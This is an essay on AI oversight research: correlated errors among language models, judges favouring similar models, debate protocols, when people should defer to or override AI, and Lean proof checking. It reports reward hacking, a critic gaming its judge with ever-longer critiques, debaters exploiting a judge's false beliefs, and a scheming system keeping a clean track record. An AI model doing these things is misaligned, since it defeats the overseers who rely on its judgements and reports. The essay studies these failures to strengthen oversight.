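*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On HELM, with 71 models, the average rate of agreement was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

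On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, with other features held constant. On HELM, agreement was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two HELM models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of these shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

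Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where another firm's model might catch a wrongful rejection. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen language models, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job.

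Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so CAPA compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own answer probabilities. For models with accuracies a and b on questions with k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). Two models that are right on 90 percent of four-option questions should agree on 81 percent by chance, and two that are right on half should agree on 33 percent. If the accurate pair agrees on 90 percent and the other pair on 60 percent, their CAPA scores are 0.46 and 0.40, a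 much smaller difference than in their observed agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores on both benchmarks tested.

Both measures wrongly treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting. Suppose two models always answer the same half of the questions correctly and have independent 50 percent chances on the rest. Their CAPA score is 0.2, even though all they have in common is which questions are easy for them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares agreement on each question with how strongly its wrong options attract other models. Some agreement may be unrelated to the question's content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure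 in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' results, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model.

### What a second opinion is worth

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model identified the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with the 98 percent expected from three independent judges of the same accuracy. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, below the judges' average of 71 percent.

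These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of another model's mistakes one such model would catch. If two models are each 92 percent accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, each is right on only about 40 percent of the cases the other gets wrong, compared with 92 percent if their errors were independent. When the two models agree, they are wrong about once in 20 cases, compared with about once in 130 if their errors were independent.

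A weaker model can flag more of a strong model's mistakes than another strong model can. The small open models were right only 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same estimate, a small model would disagree with about 55 percent of a leading model's mistakes. It would also disagree with a third of the correct answers, compared with 4 percent for another leading model. A coin toss would flag half of the mistakes and half of the correct answers. Small models are therefore useful mainly when someone can investigate many false alarms.

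Other recent results also show little benefit from voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often on four-option questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Still, someone without an answer key wouldn't know which single model to choose.

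### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared errors also distort the grades that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-form answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, even though Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

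This can happen even when a judge doesn't favor its own family of models, since a judge that gets a fact wrong will mark the same error as correct in another model's answer. Kim and colleagues examined the simplest case, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. An exact copy of the judge then scores higher than a perfect model, as with the supervisor who mislabelled the password code, so this kind of judge can't recognize a system as superhuman. On HELM, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

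Differences between models can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Students' average accuracy started at 75.1 percent and rose to 82.5 percent with their teachers' labels and 86.3 percent with correct ones. The students trained by weak teachers also learned things that training on correct labels had not taught. They correctly answered 42 percent of the test questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues estimate that combining all the knowledge of the teacher and the student trained on correct labels would give 89.2 percent accuracy.

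### Is convergence bad news?

As models improve, a larger share of the questions they seem to miss may be ones where the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are actually right 70 percent of the time will give the same answer on 38 percent of the questions that both seem to get wrong. Two models that are right 97 percent of the time will agree on 93 percent of such questions, because nearly all their shared apparent errors are correct answers scored as wrong.

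*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence to graduate-level science questions. According to the paper, the models may share misconceptions or the questions may be flawed, but 46 questions were too few to determine which.

Question difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the convergence. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between leading judges stayed at 0.47 on the general dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety dataset. But they measured difficulty by how often small models failed, which may not show what is difficult for large ones. They also found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models. This is weaker evidence about the leading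 models, which make so few errors that a few bad labels could account for many of them.

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of tempting wrong options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models gave rough estimates of quantities. Different models' answers had a correlation of 0.59, which made 30 models equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading developers' models, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation reflects events that nobody could foresee. For example, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they know.

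Convergence is therefore partly a product of flawed tests, but real shared errors remain. It is also compatible with progress, because two models that make the same errors on 5 percent of questions are better than two that make independent errors on 30 percent. But agreement between models becomes weaker evidence that they are right just as an overseer comes to rely on it more.

### Debate

A vote uses only each model's verdict, but a model that finds a mistake can also explain it to someone who can check it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

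Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below a million. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice answers 78,499, which is one too many. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After at most 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. The judge has then checked a claim about a million numbers by doing some addition and testing one of them.

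Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment, their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent if the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, and to 74.4 percent otherwise.

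### One false belief

The theorem assumes a judge who is limited but never mistaken. Suppose instead that the judge believes 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Bob can then defeat an honest Alice by disputing whichever half contains 91 until she has to say that 91 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. A false belief about just one of the million numbers is enough to decide the debate. Random mistakes would do much less harm, because other judges could recheck the last number. Irving and colleagues worried that people might keep believing what they already believed, and suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. That helps only if most of the judges don't share the false belief.

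*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overrule the judge within that limit, so the other, Alice, can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers he overrules. For example, if Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of the first million numbers, Alice cannot establish exactly how many are prime, but she can show that the count is between 78,000 and 79,000. The limit offers little protection if the debaters mostly raise questions that the judge gets wrong. One reader also asked how anyone could measure the fraction for questions without known answers.

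A liar can also exploit the limits of the other debater. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob can't tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

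*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob give each claim a probability, which here would be 90 percent. To earn a reward, Alice must pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The paper proves that an honest Bob can keep Alice from gaining from dishonesty, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

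But this protection means that an honest Alice may lose if her argument is fragile. A ten-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so if Bob gives each step an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has a 35 percent chance. A claim that most of a hundred studies support a drug is less fragile, since it can still be true if several of the studies are bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that small changes in the probabilities can't overturn. They corrected their definition of this condition in July 2026. Their method also treats human judgement as the truth in the last round, so it wouldn't help with the judge who believes 91 is prime. They leave systematic human error as an open problem.

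### Experiments with weaker judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. This supports debate, although guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent accuracy. When the judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

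AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. No form of AI jury produced a significant gain. When copies of the same model deliberated, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied groups, wrong minorities corrected their answers more often than right minorities abandoned theirs.

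Debaters can exploit weaknesses in human judges. When one debater in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias, judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier successes with simple oversight methods and concluded that the methods probably worked partly because the human evaluators knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

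*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the first condition is plausible because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

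Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic trained to find fault, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

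The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that also limits how fully an honest critic can explain a real mistake.

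## When should people defer to a system that is right more often than they are?

Even with debates and panels of AI judges, someone still has to make the final decision. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. The system has been right more often than the doctor, and this time they disagree. The doctor could follow the system, keep her own view or combine the two estimates. No fixed formula for combining them is safe in every situation, even if both estimates are perfectly calibrated.

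### Two forecasters and fifteen patients

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Each forecaster is calibrated and states a probability that the answer is yes. A forecaster answering alone would say yes if that probability is above one half and no if it is below. A combination rule turns the forecasters' probabilities into a single yes or no, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities.

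They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every possible situation. This is a low standard, since people usually combine forecasts in the hope of beating the best forecaster. Yet the theorem shows that a reliable rule must always follow the same forecaster, except when another one is completely certain. (If the chosen forecaster says exactly one half, the rule must always give the same answer.)

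For example, forecasters A and B assess 15 patients:

| Patients | A's forecast | B's forecast | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Forecaster A gives ten patients a 0.9 probability of having the disease, and nine of them have it. A gives the other five a probability of 0.4, and two of them have it. A is therefore calibrated, and so is B. If their forecasts are rounded to yes or no, each is right about 12 of the 15 patients. They disagree about two patients, neither of whom has the disease. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.65 for both, which rounds to yes, so the average is right about only 11 patients. Following whichever forecaster is more confident also gives 11 right answers.

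A rule that answers no whenever A and B disagree would get 13 right. But another clinic might have the same forecasts, with the disease present in both disputed patients, eight of the nine and one of the four. A and B would still be calibrated and right about 12 patients each. Averaging would now get 13 right, and answering no to every disagreement would get 11. People can't tell which clinic they are in from the forecasts alone, but they could from a record of how past disagreements turned out.

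### Why other rules fail somewhere

For any case in which a rule overrules a forecaster, the proof constructs a situation where that is a mistake. Suppose A gives a patient a 0.9 chance of being ill, B gives 0.4, and the rule answers that the patient is ill. This could happen with 32 patients, three of them healthy. A can't distinguish the healthy three from 27 of the ill patients, but is certain, and right, about the other two. B can't distinguish the healthy three from those two, but is certain, and right, about the 27. The three healthy patients therefore receive exactly these forecasts, and the rule wrongly calls them ill.

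A gives 30 patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 27 of them are. B gives five patients a 0.4 probability, and two of them are ill, so both systems are calibrated. A is wrong about the three healthy patients, and B is wrong about two of the ill ones. The rule is wrong about at least the three healthy patients, so it does worse than B and no better than A.

If the rule ever overrules A as well, we can build a second group in which it is worse than A and no better than B. Mixing the two groups leaves both forecasters calibrated and makes the rule worse than either. With averaging, for example, we can combine the same 32 patients with a copy in which A and B swap roles. Averaging then makes six mistakes in 64 cases, while A and B make five each. This construction fails only if there is one forecaster the rule never overrules.

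Certainty is an exception because a calibrated forecaster who says 0 or 1 is always right. A forecast of 0.95 isn't enough, because it is right 95 percent of the time on average but may be right much less often when another forecaster disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious errors. This arrangement is sensible but has no strict guarantee, since in practice people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

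The theorem is about the number of mistakes, and the result changes if we measure squared error instead. Averaging then never does worse than the worst forecaster. At the first clinic, it lowers the total squared error from 2.1 to just under 2, even though it adds a wrong answer. Guarantees are also possible if the forecasters err independently, or if the rule can learn from a joint record of forecasts and outcomes, as Schurz's meta-induction does.

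If a doctor knows only that the system is calibrated and more accurate than she is, she has good reason to follow it every time. To do better, she needs to know which cases she judges more accurately than the system does.

### A good average and the case at hand

A system that is right 90 percent of the time might be right 99 percent of the time on nine tenths of cases and 9 percent of the time on the rest. Its high average accuracy doesn't help a patient whose case falls in the last tenth.

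Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making ranges that contain the true value at least a chosen percentage of the time, on average, with very few assumptions. Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. We take 99 patients whose data we did not use to fit the model, rank them by how far its predictions missed, and find the 90th smallest miss. If that is 4 points, we report every new prediction as a range of plus or minus 4. A new patient's miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the range will contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time. This works however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide ranges. It requires new patients to come from the same source as the old ones.

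*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that a doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none under the age of 25. A patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like her. Earlier proofs show that when patients' characteristics vary continuously, this guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, because the ranges would need to be infinitely wide on average. The data include nobody exactly like her, and without assumptions, people exactly like her could respond very differently from everyone else. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar proofs about estimating the average or median response for a given kind of patient.

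Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, including groups nobody has thought of. One way is to raise overall coverage to 99.5 percent. Even if all the misses fell within a single tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5 percent of that group. The ranges would be much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Protecting every group as small as 1 percent would require overall coverage of 99.95 percent.

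We can do more with extra data or assumptions. If someone names separate groups in advance, such as men under 25, we can rank the misses within each group and get a guarantee for each. A 95 percent range then needs at least 19 held-out patients per group. We can also handle overlapping groups if the collection of groups is not too complex for the amount of data. If similar patients respond similarly, coverage for individuals can approach the target as the data grow.

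The system may still do badly on groups of cases that nobody thought to name, like the positions with rings of stones that KataGo misjudged. But the possibility of such a group doesn't by itself justify overruling the system, because the doctor's own accuracy is also an average and may hide kinds of cases that the doctor tends to get wrong.

### When does overruling a system help?

On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose she catches 80 percent of a system's wrong answers and mistakenly reverses 5 percent of its right ones. Her effect depends on how good the system is:

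| System's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 92% |
| 95% | 40 | about 48 | about 94% |
| 99% | 8 | about 50 | about 95% |

She raises the weakest system's accuracy by 12 percentage points and lowers the strongest's by about 4, although her own skill stays the same. She neither helps nor hurts a system that is about 94 percent accurate. To improve a more accurate one, she would have to object more selectively.

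### How people and AI systems perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effect sizes below are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations:

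| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but a team usually did worse than its better member would have done alone. The gain for creating content came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Part of the overall loss may be a winner's curse, because the comparison uses whichever member happened to score higher in that experiment. This probably doesn't explain the large difference between tasks where people were better and tasks where AI was better.

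In one of the studies, an AI system was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55 percent accurate on the reviews and reached 69 percent with the system's help, which was still worse than the system alone. On the birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. If so, human judgement adds least on the tasks where the system outperforms people the most.

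People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, so the results are weak evidence about other arrangements. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although that could reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage.

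Medical trials show a similar pattern. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out useful suggestions from the model. Including them would have made the plans better than either the doctors' or the model's, but the doctors would have had to recognize which suggestions were useful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three other trials, none of which found that doctors with AI clearly outperformed AI alone.

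Shared errors limit panels of AI judges, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that they limit what doctors and language models can add to each other's work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for how human and model errors must be related for the two combined to do better than either alone. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests, and prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

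### Why people use advice badly

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines, to see what happens when people and AI disagree. In every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own judgement wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. People adopted the AI's correct answer only 34 percent of the time, but kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. By these averages, they ended up right in about 18 of these 34 cases, whereas always following the AI would have made them right in about 21.

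Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

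The procedure improved accuracy by agreeing with the AI more often when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice. The same averages imply that the second person settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, which is as many as always following the AI would have. The procedure therefore raises average accuracy but is a poor way to catch the AI's mistakes.

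People can also trust advice too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 participants difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With access to the AI, they almost never did, and they were right only about a third as often as participants without it. Their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalizing mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments tested only responses to wrong advice, so they don't show how much harm AI advice does overall.

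### The case for committing in advance

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people should sometimes give up the final say, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most. Someone who knows this about herself should commit in advance to following the system, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If she doesn't, others may make the commitment for her.

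The figures from Berger and colleagues support part of this argument. When correct advice contradicted them, people rejected it about two thirds of the time, and always following the AI would have raised their average accuracy. But in some datasets, people with advice did better than the AI alone, so always following it would have made them less accurate.

A more general argument for deference is that if a system is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasons with its answer is likely to make you less accurate, so you should simply adopt its answer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds this appealing but objects that a reliable authority can still miss something a less expert person knows. Users of an opaque system may wrongly assume that it has taken everything into account. A doctor who stops reasoning about the diagnosis herself also has nothing to fall back on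 if the system fails.

Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of a bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. For instance, a patient might mention a symptom that is not in the records the system read.

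The last exception is the most valuable and the easiest to misuse, because a confident person can nearly always think of something the system might have overlooked. Himmelreich thinks people make this kind of judgement badly. A hospital could partly address his concern by writing down the exceptions in advance and recording how often each kind of override turns out to be right. That record would supply the joint data that Peng and colleagues' theorem shows to be necessary.

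Odysseus also committed himself only for a single stretch of sea and a danger he knew about, while his crew kept control of the ship. A commitment to follow an AI system depends on evidence about a particular version of it and a particular kind of question. That evidence may no longer apply if the developer replaces the model or users start asking it other kinds of questions.

### The case for keeping an override

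Someone can reasonably think that a system is probably right and still insist on being able to stop it. In the earlier example, a reviewer of a 99 percent accurate system catches 8 errors in 1,000 cases and objects to about 50 right answers. If each objection reverses the answer, she does more harm than good. If it only pauses the decision until someone can find the right answer, she is worth having whenever a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A missed error in a drug dose or an irreversible military action can do far more harm than that.

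A track record of correct answers is also little evidence of a system's goals, since a scheming system would have an excellent record too. Himmelreich's argument is about systems that advise people on decisions, and it is much weaker for systems that act on their own in a wide range of situations.

The ability to override a system is useful only if the person who has it can use it well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four requirements: enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. It also notes the irony that developers often build AI systems to avoid human failings, but organizations then ask the same fallible people to supervise them. AI agents may take many steps before anyone looks, so *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that the overseer must be able to intervene in time.

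Deferring can also weaken the skills an overseer needs. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. She may gradually lose the ability to notice what is missing. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated system misled them, even though the information they needed was in front of them.

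A better system can still leave fewer errors undetected. If its error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent while the share of errors its overseer catches falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, undetected errors fall from 20 per 1,000 cases to 8. But the overseer then offers much less protection if the system starts to fail in a new way. The article recommends that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. Berger and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, which would build some of that practice into ordinary work.

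## What can be checked without trusting the system?

An overseer who defers to a system because of its track record has to hope that the next case resembles the earlier ones. For some kinds of work, she can check the result instead. In the debate about a 600-digit number, neither side could find the prime factors, but if someone had proposed two, a computer could have multiplied them in a fraction of a second. If the product matches the original number, it doesn't matter how biased the learner that found them was.

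### Seventeen million lines of proof

A mathematical proof has the same property if it includes every step. Published proofs leave gaps for readers to fill, and readers sometimes overlook a gap that nobody can fill. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, one rule allows the conclusion "the square of 7 is odd" from "7 is odd" and "the square of every odd number is odd". A program can confirm that this step follows the rule without any information about the proof's overall strategy.

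Lean, the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians, checks every proof with a small component called the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that the parts that help people write proofs are untrusted by design, because an attacker could bypass them (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An author's inductive bias affects which proofs the author finds, but a correct kernel will still reject an invalid proof.

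Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers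 written in different programming languages had accepted it.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes checking the proof himself on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no error in about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

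Rubinstein has also been writing a readable account of the proof with the help of AI. His 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation of why.

### What people still had to confirm

The kernel confirms that a proof proves a particular formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

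If a formal statement is false, nobody can prove it, so the mistake would eventually come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean theorems. Xena estimates that in around 38 of these 290, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

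The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because a formal statement of it, vetted by experts, existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

Other theorems are much harder to state. A recent AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library that AI also wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof's existence is reasonable evidence against random slips in the definitions, since most would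 make such a precise statement false and so unprovable. It is weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a separately written checker in another language.

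De Moura found two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of an expression, and the proof happened to put something there that the old nanoda also accepted. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel missed, and he compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then fails to start. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. The checkers' errors overlap, as those of AI judges do, but apparently much less.

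A better remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler could still introduce bugs when it turns the checker into a running program, so a second version uses another language and a different compiler. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

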